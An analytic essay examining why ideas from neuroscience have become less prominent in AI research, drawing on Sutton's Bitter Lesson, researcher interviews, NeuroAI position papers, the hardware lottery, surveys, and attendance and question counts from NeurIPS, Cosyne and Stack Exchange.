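People who think AI has outgrown biology often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods able to use ever more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won mainly by searching deeply through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

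According to Sutton, researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then stalls, and a simpler method that uses more computation does better.

The argument depends on whether built-in knowledge keeps a program from using new computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that this knowledge makes a program as strong as a plain one with ten times the computing power, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the program with built-in knowledge can't use the new computing power, the plain one catches up in under seven years, but if both can use it equally well, the tenfold lead never shrinks. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge usually does hinder a program's use of computing power, because it complicates the method. Any biological feature should therefore be judged by whether its benefit lasts as systems grow.

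One feature with biological roots has lasted. Sutton names convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems keep.

The essay never mentions neuroscience. Sutton criticizes "building in how we think we think", which means relying on guesses about our own thinking, and recordings from neurons are not guesses of that kind. The vocal tract is the only anatomy in his examples, and none of them tests a finding about nerve cells. He also recommends building in methods that can discover things. A learning rule taken from the brain would fit that advice, but a hand-made copy of one animal's visual cortex would not.

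According to the encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson*, a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This shows how researchers came to work, but not whether they were following the evidence or a fashion.

### People who changed their minds

Some of the clearest statements against biology come from people who used to look to the brain for ideas. DeepMind (2017) called the need for neuroscience and AI to come together "more urgent than ever before". Six years later its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at an event run by MIT CBMM, a centre for the study of brains and minds. In the transcript, *CBMM10 Panel*, he sees room for more ideas from neuroscience, especially about memory, but adds that "perhaps the peak of that has passed now".

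Hassabis dated the change of mind to four or five years before the panel, when researchers found that language models improved predictably with size. He had expected AI to need a body, or at least a simulated world, to learn abstract concepts. Text from the internet turned out to be enough for much of this. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. Without those fuels, he said, people would have had to go straight to nuclear or solar power. The comparison suggests that biology could matter again if progress comes to depend on something that text can't supply.

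Geoffrey Hinton credited neuroscience with the idea that a big network of simple units can learn complicated things by changing the strengths of its connections, and doubted that anyone would have tried neural networks without it. For 50 years he had also believed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he told the panel, "I no longer really believe that". He had come to suspect that digital networks are a better form of intelligence, because they pack more knowledge into fewer connections than brains do and engineers can make many copies that behave identically. He thought evolution could not have produced them because they use too much energy.

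Hinton also questioned a favourite argument of biology's defenders, that brains need far less data. He said people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. A large language model already trained on a great deal of text can also learn a new task from a few examples. This is a good reply about learning new tasks, but the total amount of data still differs greatly. An undergraduate has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while large language models train on trillions.

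Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, thought the brain might still hold one, two or three big ideas for AI. He thought it was difficult to distinguish them from an enormous number of possibly incidental facts about neurons.

In an online exchange about a paper that promoted neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI, one commenter argued that insights from neuroscience had steadily become less important relative to others. Another replied that the past is a poor guide to the future, because with enough public money the resolution of brain scans could improve a hundredfold in ten years, and AI models could then learn directly from the data. The first commenter agreed that better measurements might bring more useful insights, but pointed out that the paper relied on neuroscience's past influence.

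The first commenter has the better argument. Anyone who cites the historical record as evidence has to accept the recent part too. The scanning example is also weak because it concerned functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow over seconds. Neurons fire in thousandths of a second, and a sharper image wouldn't fix that difference in speed.

### What NeuroAI researchers think is missing

Defenders of biology reply by listing what AI still can't do. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) accept that much of machine learning now develops independently of neuroscience and that only a minority of researchers bring in new ideas from it, and they call this a missed opportunity.

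Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test". Alan Turing's original test requires a machine to hold a conversation that a judge can't distinguish from a person's, while the new one requires it to match an animal's behavior. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with simple creatures such as worms and flies, mostly in simulation, and work up to primates. Abstract thought evolved recently and rests on much older skills of perception and movement, so Zador and colleagues expect a machine with those skills to be much closer to human intelligence.

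Not everyone accepts that. Hinton told the MIT panel that he had once asked the psychologist Steven Pinker how far a complete understanding of rats would get us towards understanding human intelligence, and Pinker thought it would be much less than halfway. Progress in AI since 2022 partly supports Pinker's view, because language models learned to pass professional exams without first learning to do what a rat does.

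Zador and colleagues also point to AI's energy use. Training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on 20 watts, or about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, so the same energy could power one brain for about 5,700 years, or the brains of about 285 people from birth to age 20. But each of those people would have to learn everything separately, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it for millions of users. Running the copies also takes energy, so it is still fair to criticize AI's efficiency, but comparing training energy alone makes the gap look larger than it is.

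*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a 2025 workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, adds more specific proposals. One is to design a robot's body and controller together, rather than in separate teams as engineers usually do. In an animal's leg, springy tendons store and return energy, which leaves less for the nervous system to control. The paper also recommends that machines learn by predicting the results of their own actions. A child spends months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", whereas a language model learns the word only from its use in text.

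These are sensible proposals for robotics, but an engineer could arrive at both by observing toddlers, without any recent discovery about neurons.

The two position papers also disagree about language models. The 2022 paper says they remain very poor at some reasoning tasks and lack common sense. The 2026 paper says they have become "impressively robust" within language, and instead criticises AI's physical abilities, saying that it "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table". Embodiment was already central to the 2022 paper, so this change is not simply a retreat. But the language problems eased mainly through larger models and better training, without a new idea from neuroscience, which counts in Sutton's favour.

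The 2026 paper predicts that today's methods will reach a limit at some point, "in three years or in fifteen". Such a forecast would be hard to disprove. The embodied Turing test is more useful because it could settle the matter. If robots trained by general methods learn to build dams and clear tables, the case for new ideas from neuroscience will be much weaker.

### Could the brain make AI safer?

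Some neuroscientists have also recently argued that studying the brain could help make AI safer. Humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore without constantly hurting themselves, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning rules, engineers might be able to copy what produces them. Their proposals include imitating the brain's representations of the world, training models on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks.

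Much of this work concerns motives. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone discussed the idea that the brain's reward functions matter more than its architecture. On this view, the brain is special less for how it learns than for its many inborn signals about what is worth learning. Zador is similarly interested in how animals balance many goals at once, according to The Transmitter (2024). *What AI can learn from hunger*, an essay on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page, proposes that safety researchers study how a small set of wants keeps control over a much larger thinking system.

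Hunger is an awkward model for controlling AI, because built-in drives don't control people very firmly. People drink calorie-free sweet drinks, go on hunger strikes and use contraception. An AI system that got around its built-in drives as readily as people do would worry most safety researchers. People are also a doubtful model of safe behaviour in general. They cooperate, but they also deceive each other, and much of their good conduct depends on living among others of roughly equal power.

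Sutton's objection concerns what makes AI capable, so it doesn't apply to this argument. A general method with enough computing power may produce a very capable system without making it safe. Even Hassabis, who thought the flow of ideas had probably peaked, wanted neuroscientists to help analyse what goes on inside AI models, and said the field needed about a hundred times more such research. This is a different kind of biological contribution, because it draws on neuroscientists' skills in analysing complicated networks and doesn't require those networks to resemble a brain.

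There is little evidence so far. The simulated visual cortex that made image classifiers harder to fool is the closest thing to a controlled test, but much of its benefit came from added noise.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. By this explanation, biology could have lost its place in AI without running out of ideas.

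Neural networks themselves lost out for decades. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by 1989, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks until after 2010. Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which work through instructions more or less one at a time and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. A neural network needs enormous numbers of simple multiplications that a machine could do in parallel. Graphics processors, designed for video games, happened to be good at this. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

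Software also contributed. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

In the 1980s, supporters of neural networks used evidence about the brain to argue that their methods would need massive parallel computation. They were right, but no one had a cheap machine that could provide it until about twenty years later.

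Hooker worries that the same thing is happening to newer ideas, because chip designers build for today's neural networks. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design for uses they expect to last. Capsule networks, a type of image-recognition network that Hinton helped invent, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised ones. Hooker points out that the brain differs from current networks in several ways, including its reliance on local changes to synapses, and suggests that a different combination of hardware and algorithm might work better.

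Hinton gave the MIT panel the example of fast weights, an idea from biology. Fast weights are temporary changes in connection strength that hold information about recent events, as some synapses do. Suppose a chip processes 100 examples at once through a million connections. With ordinary weights, it fetches a million numbers from memory and uses each of them 100 times. With fast weights, each example has its own version of every connection, so the chip has to fetch 100 million numbers and use each one once. Hinton thought people might eventually adopt fast weights on a different kind of hardware.

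The computational neuroscientist David Sussillo has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, and has also held a post at Stanford University. He developed a way of training recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and so make less use of parallel chips than transformers do. The podcast episode *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me* (Into the Impossible, 2026) discusses whether AI is now stuck with transformers and graphics processors. Its description says that studying the brain "may be the only way out of AI's current limitations". *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (The Transmitter, 2026), an October interview with Sussillo, has a more modest caption saying that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still yield discoveries useful to AI in the long term. The podcast's description is advertising, so the caption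 is probably a safer guide to his views.

Two later papers reply to Hooker. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that a hardware lottery can also speed up progress, because it concentrates effort on methods that people can use immediately. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, because writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet helps create a market for those chips.

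A more basic difficulty is that any failed idea can claim to have had the wrong hardware. Hooker admits that it is "hard to model the counterfactual", meaning how an idea would have done on other machines. One partial test is to compare methods at a size that existing chips can manage, and to look at accuracy instead of speed. Feedback alignment and target propagation did much worse than backpropagation in a comparison of that kind, so slow chips can't be the main reason for that result. (They might still be part of it, since a method that runs slowly gets less tuning.)

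The hardware explanation is more convincing for fast weights and spiking networks, where speed and energy are the main concerns. But brain-inspired chips have existed for years. Zador and colleagues, who support the idea, conceded in 2022 that these chips had no "killer application", were hard to train, and were far less useful than ordinary ones.

### Test scores, money and speed

AI researchers are keen to try new ideas, including ideas from the brain. But according to *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020), that interest "can fade without a relatively quick demonstrated impact on accepted benchmarks", the standard tests researchers use to compare systems.

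Sensible researchers could neglect a valuable line of research. Suppose that in any year a small change to a transformer has a 60% chance of raising a test score by one point, and a new learning rule based on the brain has a 5% chance of raising it by 30 points. The learning rule would add an average of 1.5 points a year and the small change 0.6, so the field would gain if some people worked on the learning rule. But a doctoral student with three years has a 94% chance of at least one success with small changes, and only a 14% chance with the learning rule. Most students would choose the small changes, and most supervisors would advise them to.

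The numbers are invented, and they give the biological idea a higher average value, which people who accept Sutton's argument would dispute. So incentives can explain why few people work on biological ideas, but we'd need other evidence to say that the field is worse off as a result.

Funding has the same effect. *NeuroAI and Beyond* reports that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, nearly all of it in transformers that train on huge fixed datasets. At the MIT panel, David Siegel, a hedge fund co-founder, said that companies tend to choose one approach and keep improving it while universities move between ideas, which he considered a natural division of labour. But this division works only if universities keep trying different ideas, and academics have little reason to do so when they need the same test scores as everyone else. Pietro Perona, who works at both Caltech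 and Amazon, told the panel that scientists often judge their progress by simple-minded benchmarks from somebody else's paper, without knowing whether the scores mean anything.

Sutskever answered that competition also hurts short-sighted companies, because a company that focuses only on its current product will fall behind in a year or two. DeepMind showed long-term interests by employing neuroscientists for years and publishing studies of dopamine that had no obvious commercial use.

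Benchmarks have also helped biology at times. Chance and colleagues note that convolutional networks became popular only after AlexNet, one such network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012, more than thirty years after Fukushima's neocognitron. A puzzle benchmark likewise drew attention to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and then helped to show which of its parts mattered. Biological ideas that raise scores quickly are readily accepted. Ideas that take longer to raise scores are at a disadvantage, including many that have nothing to do with biology.

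### Two fields with different aims

Chance and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States think the two fields drift apart because they ask different questions. Neuroscientists often ask what something is, for example what types of cell a piece of cortex contains. Their funders want treatments for disease, and a treatment needs a target, such as a particular kind of cell that has gone wrong. AI researchers mostly ask what something does, because they need a system that performs a task. Both fields also ask how the parts work together, and ideas pass between them most easily on that question.

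If a neuroscientist discovers a new type of inhibitory neuron, an engineer can't use the finding until someone works out what the cell contributes to the circuit. An engineer's general account of inhibition in artificial networks is just as hard for a neuroscientist to test, because the neuroscientist can't tell from it which cells to look at.

Hubel and Wiesel's model of simple and complex cells did influence AI, and Chance and colleagues suggest that its lack of anatomical detail helped. Nobody had confirmed the wiring, so the model was simple enough for Fukushima to build. Neuroscientists now collect far more detailed data, but attempts to use neuroscience in AI have not kept pace. This could explain why the citation analysis in The Transmitter found that AI researchers draw largely on classical concepts, though recent neuroscience may contain nothing that AI needs.

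Comments from people in industry partly support Chance and colleagues. Sutskever described the same problem from an engineer's point of view when he complained about too many facts. Hassabis told the MIT panel that he had seen no major advances in the neuroscience of learning or representation in recent years, though he admitted he had moved away from the field and might have missed them.

But poor communication can't be the only reason, because some people understand both fields. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience, and Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology. Both knew the vocabulary and still concluded that AI had already taken most of what it could use from biology. Poor communication is a more plausible explanation for the average AI researcher, who has never taken a course on the brain. Zador and colleagues seem to agree, since they consider it essential to train people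 who know both fields well.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly everyone quoted on this subject has a stake in the answer. When Zador was asked at a 2024 panel about a poor idea from his career, he talked about his doctoral thesis, which he describes in the transcript of Brain Inspired's *BI 187* as a search for features of biological networks that artificial ones lacked. So he has held much the same view since he was a student. He and 26 others open their 2022 paper by calling neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI, which became "an essential driver" in the version published the next year. They end the 2022 paper by asking for money for training programmes, a shared computing platform and basic research.

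The position papers are also less independent than they look. Sussillo and Marblestone both co-wrote the 2022 paper, and Zador, Blake Richards and Terrence Sejnowski wrote parts of both that paper and *NeuroAI and Beyond*. James Aimone co-wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond* and the paper by Chance and colleagues, which Marblestone edited for the journal. Because these four sources come from one overlapping community, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. The community does include some eminent engineers, since Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

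Researchers on the other side also have a stake in the argument. Sutton says search and learning are the methods that win in the long run, and he has spent his career on learning. Hassabis and Sutskever were running or helping to run companies that had invested heavily in large networks.

Hinton's statement that he no longer believed in brain-like AI is more credible because he had argued for it for half a century and gained nothing obvious by saying he had changed his mind. But the statement is good evidence only about his own experience. He had tried many ideas from the brain and found that the later ones helped less, which doesn't tell him whether ideas that nobody has tried would help.

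Position papers also get history wrong in predictable ways. *NeuroAI and Beyond* opens with a list of AI's major advances and calls each "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". The list includes temporal-difference learning, although according to the same paragraph, Sutton and Barto developed it independently of the dopamine research. The paper also says that the major architectural ideas all came from academic research and that industry "scaled them but did not generate them". It counts the transformer among these ideas, but most of the transformer's designers worked at Google.

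Even inventors are unreliable about where their ideas came from. Hinton told the MIT panel that dropout, which switches off random artificial neurons, came from thinking about how real neurons occasionally fail to spike. The main paper on dropout, which Hinton co-wrote in 2014, compares it instead to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work only in combination. Hinton has also told a story about a bank that kept moving its tellers around, he supposed to stop them from conspiring to commit fraud. All three may have played a part. But someone who heard only one would form a definite, and probably wrong, idea of how much dropout owes to neuroscience.

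### What larger groups of researchers think

Surveys reach people who don't write position papers. The most relevant one is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which questioned people who study natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language. It ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The analysis covered 327 researchers who had each written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences, about 5% of those who qualified. Of the 327, 73% worked in universities and 58% in the United States. Many had heard about the survey on Twitter, so the sample was not random.

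Only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Because a single important unsolved problem would make the statement false, someone could disagree with it while thinking that scaling would solve nearly everything.

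Sixty-one percent agreed with another statement, that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take "clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results" of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to meet that standard. They thought those systems took little from cognitive science beyond rough versions of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old. The prediction is about 2030, so it is too early to say who was right. The statement also left out neuroscience, so it is only indirect evidence about biology.

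The survey also supports the financial explanation. Among respondents, 74% thought private companies had too much influence over the field, including 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry. More than 72% thought researchers put too much emphasis on scaling up models.

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. They answered before much of AI's recent progress and might answer differently now. People who doubt that scaling is enough may also expect a new idea to come from logic, robotics or another kind of neural network rather than from biology.

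After each group of statements in the 2022 survey, respondents guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, which makes the survey especially useful for judging demand. On average they guessed that 47% would endorse the strong claim about scaling, almost three times the true figure. A large majority wanted NLP researchers to give higher priority to "insights and methods from relevant domain sciences", with cognitive science as one of the examples, but respondents greatly underestimated how many others wanted the same.

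Michael and colleagues warn that mistakes like these can change what people work on, because a young researcher may avoid a topic that seems important if colleagues don't appear to value it. None of the four explanations covers this case, in which a biological question could go unasked even though it was useful, suited the hardware and would have interested most researchers.

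## Where biological questions are asked today

Biological questions may be rare in AI communities because people now ask them elsewhere. That would be less of a problem than if people were neglecting them, and there are enough records from conferences and question sites to check whether it is true.

### How NeurIPS changed

NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, began as a meeting about brains as well as machines. In 1982 Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an engineer at Caltech, organised a workshop on Hopfield's model of memory. Seventy-five people came, according to Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*. A meeting in 1986 drew about 150. In November 1987 about 600 scientists, including biologists, travelled to Denver for the first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which was abbreviated as NIPS until 2018.

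In Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, Abu-Mostafa recalls inviting two people to speak first, the chip designer Carver Mead for the engineering side of neural networks and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski for the biological side. James Bower was the link to the Society for Neuroscience. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* lists the 90 papers, which include simulations of the neocortex and of the brain area that handles smell, and a network that learned to play backgammon. Sejnowski worked on the engineering side too, as a co-author of the backgammon paper.

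NIPS's *Call for Papers* (1989) described the conference as "relatively small", put neuroscience first among five subject areas, and invited papers on new tools for recording from neurons. Hanson's *NIPS-90 CALL For Papers* (1990) announced six areas. The table compares that call with the latest one, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026).

| | 1990 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject areas | 6 | 21 |
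| Areas for the brain and mind | "Neuroscience" and "Cognitive Science & AI" | "Neuroscience and cognitive science" |
| Position of neuroscience in the list | First | Ninth |
| Examples given for neuroscience | Development, synapses, learning and memory, studies of living nervous systems | None |

The move from first place to ninth means little, because the 2026 list puts deep learning twentieth. The share of headings is more informative. Brain and mind had two of the six headings in 1990, one of which also covered AI, and now share one of 21. However, headings can cover very different numbers of papers, so their share of headings doesn't measure their share of papers.

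NIPS drifted towards statistics before it turned to deep learning. Lazzaro (1994), an area chair, told hearing researchers that neuroscience work had been well received at the conference, and Solla (1999) sent out a call that still carried the old subtitle, "Natural and Synthetic". *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) sorted NIPS papers from 1987 to 2015 into 31 topics by the words they used. Optimisation and Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, became more popular, while neural network architecture declined steadily. Since artificial neural networks were also losing ground, this was not a turn against biology in particular.

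Large language models overtook reinforcement learning at NeurIPS by 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), though older subjects kept a high number of papers even as their share fell. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common keywords in about 5,500 papers. Five are spellings of "large language model", two are spellings of "reinforcement learning", and the other is "diffusion models". The least common of the eight appears on 65 papers, so no neuroscience keyword can appear on more than 65, or about 1.2% of the total. Neuroscience as a whole could account for more papers, because authors probably split it among several terms, as they do with language models.

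The field's growth alone could explain much of biology's disappearance from view. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1990* lists 143 papers, including a study of the salamander retina and a network that traded commodities. If a third of them, 48 papers, were biological, the same number would be less than 1% of the 5,290 papers the conference accepted in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions more than doubled, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

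The acceptance rate has not fallen, either. Lazzaro reported that about 5% of submissions became talks and 20% became posters, and about a quarter of submissions were accepted in 2025. These rates cover all subjects, so reviewers may still have treated neuroscience differently.

NeurIPS organisers still give biology some prominence. In 2025, Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, was one of the conference's six invited speakers, and its Sejnowski–Hinton Prize went to the 2016 paper on feedback alignment, the biologically motivated alternative to backpropagation. A NeuroAI workshop at the December 2024 meeting invited papers of up to five pages on brain-inspired designs but did not publish them as formal proceedings, so a place there is worth less to a researcher who needs publications than one in the main programme.

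### Cosyne and the other specialist meetings

Computational and Systems Neuroscience, or Cosyne, is now the largest conference for people who study the brain with mathematics. It is a natural place to look for biologists who stopped going to NeurIPS.

| Meeting | Year | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS | 1987 | about 600 |
| NIPS | 2010 | 1,354 |
| NIPS | 2015 | 3,852 |
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 13,000 |
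| NeurIPS | 2025 | about 26,400, including 2,366 online |
| Cosyne | 2026 | 1,366 |

Cosyne is more than twice the size of the first NIPS and almost exactly the size of NIPS in 2010. By that measure, research on how brains compute has not shrunk. It looks small because NeurIPS has grown to about 19 times Cosyne's size.

Anthony Zador, Alex Pouget, Carlos Brody and Michael Shadlen founded Cosyne in 2004, years before NIPS began its rapid growth. Cosyne's founding therefore doesn't fit a simple story of biologists being crowded out. In *The origins of COSYNE*, an essay for The Transmitter, Zador (2024) recalls that in the late 1980s NIPS was one of the few meetings where computational neuroscientists felt welcome, since experimenters were sceptical of theory. He says he helped start Cosyne to get theorists and experimenters talking to each other. The founders wanted a meeting that most animal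 experimenters would attend, which NIPS had never offered.

Cosyne lists topics such as dendritic computation, reward systems, attention and networks of spiking neurons. These overlap with the biology in AI's history, but the questions they raise there are about brains. A question like "would an AI system learn better if its units had dendrites?" is about AI, though its answer depends on biology, and someone could attend Cosyne for years without hearing it discussed.

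The links between computational neuroscience and AI may be loosening. The welcome page for the Cosyne conference listed artificial intelligence among the fields it brings together in 2026 but not in 2027, though a web editor may simply have shortened the text. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (ccli, 2026), a neuroscientist's account of the 2026 meeting, is better evidence, though it is one person's impression. It describes a keynote by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who asked the audience to help explain what happens inside language models. Olah argued that these models are easier to study than brains because researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment, but the audience applauded a hostile question.

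According to ccli, people who wanted to study intelligence and people who wanted to understand the brain could both work in neuroscience ten years ago. The first group has mostly moved to AI, which has far more money, while the second has stayed. ccli agreed with Olah's arguments but was still more interested in the intelligence of worms. If this is typical, biologically grounded questions about AI have lost both audiences, because most people at NeurIPS find them too biological and most people at Cosyne find them too focused on machines.

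The Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN), first held in 2017, comes closer to being a regular venue for biological questions. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 covers research where AI, neuroscience and cognitive science meet. The organisers have added a proceedings track, citing NeurIPS as an example of how a conference can publish reviewed work quickly and cheaply. The track offers researchers in these fields a kind of publication that used to require submitting to a machine learning conference.

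The swarm and evolutionary research communities, by contrast, developed outside NeurIPS. The conference, then called NIPS, mentioned neither evolution nor swarms in its 1989 and 1990 calls for papers, so it had little of this work to lose. A conference on genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by mutation and selection, had already begun in 1985, and Marco Dorigo started a series of workshops on ant algorithms in Brussels in 1998. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that topics associated with "neural and evolutionary computing", an arXiv preprint category, had lost relative importance since the 2010s, even though neural networks were booming. This is probably because most people working on neural networks now file their papers under machine learning.

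A general conference on neural networks can still cover biology. The European Neural Network Society's *Conference topics* for its 2026 meeting includes a full neuroscience section, with entries for spike decoding and brain imaging, right after a section that includes large language models.

### What people ask on question sites

Conference programmes record what professionals present. The questions on Stack Exchange also show what students and amateurs want to know. Stack Exchange is a network of sites, including one on artificial intelligence, where anyone can post a question and readers vote on the answers.

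Under that site's rules, theoretical, philosophical, social and historical questions are welcome. The rules list evolutionary computation and swarm intelligence as suitable subjects, with ant colony optimisation as an example. Neuroscience is not on the list, but no rule excludes it. The rules also list 14 other Stack Exchange sites that overlap with this one, including Psychology & Neuroscience, Philosophy and Robotics, and say that some questions probably fit on several sites. Someone with a question about neurons could take this as a hint to ask it elsewhere, although the rules treat statistics and mathematics the same way.

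Users have never discussed the boundary much. One posted *Which questions related to cognitive science are on topic* and asked specifically for answers from people who had studied the subject. *Questions tagged on-topic*, the site's list of debates about its scope, shows that the post had 37 views and no answers. Some of the other debates had just as few views, but nearly all of them received an answer.

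Users label questions with tags, which give a rough count by subject. Stack Exchange defines the cognitive science tag as covering uses of cognitive science in AI "and vice versa". A copy of the site's *Tags* page saved in April 2026 lists the 36 largest tags. The neural networks tag has 2,625 questions, reinforcement learning 2,553, backpropagation 268 and gradient descent, the smallest, 223. None of the 36 is for neuroscience, cognitive science or swarms, so any tag for those subjects has at most 223 questions, less than a tenth as many as neural networks.

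The rules list swarm intelligence but not neuroscience, yet both have question counts below the same cutoff. Explicitly listing a topic as welcome is therefore not enough to bring in many questions. Counting biology tags also misses some biological questions. For example, someone who asks whether real neurons could carry out backpropagation might tag the question only "backpropagation".

Few of these questions seem to have moved to the specialist site, Psychology & Neuroscience, formerly called Cognitive Sciences. *There's two separate yet related Stack Exchange sites for Cognitive Sciences* explains that the site accepts questions on neuroscience and neurobiology, and according to Stack Exchange, it has a tag for computational neuroscience and a related one for neural networks. But *Linked Questions* includes an appeal headed "Why aren't we asking more questions?" from a time when the site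 was getting 2.3 questions a day, or about 840 a year. Those covered all of psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, so only a fraction could have concerned AI.

Newer sites may be narrower. In *AI Tech*, matthewsnyder (2023) proposed a question site on another network, Codidact, that would exclude posts not about AI models and, as a rule of thumb, any machine learning topic that was well understood before 2015. That rule would exclude Hopfield networks, temporal-difference learning and ant colony optimisation. This was one user's proposal, though, and is weak evidence of what most AI researchers would want.

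People on some forums do discuss biology. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for the discussion forum LessWrong, shows dozens of comments on posts about the brain. One of these posts, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) by Steven Byrnes, has 137 points and 41 comments. Byrnes discusses rats that had learned to avoid a lever because it signalled a disgustingly salty squirt of water. When researchers made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats went straight to the lever. Byrnes asks how a brain can come to want something it has only ever disliked, and what that might mean for designing an AI system's motives. Most of the people who responded to this biological question were there to talk about AI and reasoning.

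### After ChatGPT

Since late 2022, people have been able to ask chatbots such questions. The resulting drop in questions is clearest on Stack Overflow, a programming site and by far the largest in the Stack Exchange network. The question totals come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
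| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three. Chatbots did not start the decline, and Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* against blaming them for all of the later drop, because the site's moderators also went on strike in 2023. Still, there is strong evidence that chatbots caused much of it. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) cites one study in which activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply compared with similar forums, and another in which activity fell most where a chatbot could answer the questions.

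Not all other sites have declined as Stack Overflow did. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimated that posts in Reddit communities devoted to factual questions rose by 5.1% relative to other communities. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14.5%, which rules out a similar collapse. AI Stack Exchange seems to have stalled. Copies of its *Tags* page from May 2025 and April 2026 show that most of the large tags barely changed and several lost questions, presumably because users or moderators deleted some. The tag for large language models was an exception, growing from about 230 to about 290 questions.

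Biological questions might become a larger share of the questions asked in AI communities even if their number falls. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that common topics on Stack Overflow shrank while rare ones became more prominent. Chatbots learn from text, so they probably do best on subjects that people have written about a great deal. If a site's common topics fall from 1,000 questions to 100 and its rare ones from 100 to 30, the rare ones rise from 9% of the total to 23%, even though there are 70% fewer of them.

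### The loop between askers and answerers

Low numbers of biological questions may sustain themselves. Biologists have little reason to visit a site with few such questions, so the ones that do appear get weak answers from people who don't know the subject, or no answers at all. The next person with a biological question then asks it elsewhere. Members of the Psychology & Neuroscience site recognized part of this problem when they debated its future. The 2017 post *(2) Scope* observes that a site's scope determines "which groups of experts we do and don't want to include".

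The loop can take hold suddenly. Suppose a site gets 60 biological questions a month, spread evenly over ten specialities such as vision, memory and insect behaviour. Each speciality has one expert, who keeps visiting as long as it gets at least five questions a month. At 60 questions, each expert finds six and stays. If the total drops by a third, to 40, each finds four and all ten leave. Getting back to 60 is then difficult, because people who might return to ask questions have nobody to answer them. A subject with thousands of questions could lose a third of them and keep its experts.

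A community can end up without biology even if no one judged it useless, just as the ants in the double-bridge experiment could settle on either of two equally good branches.

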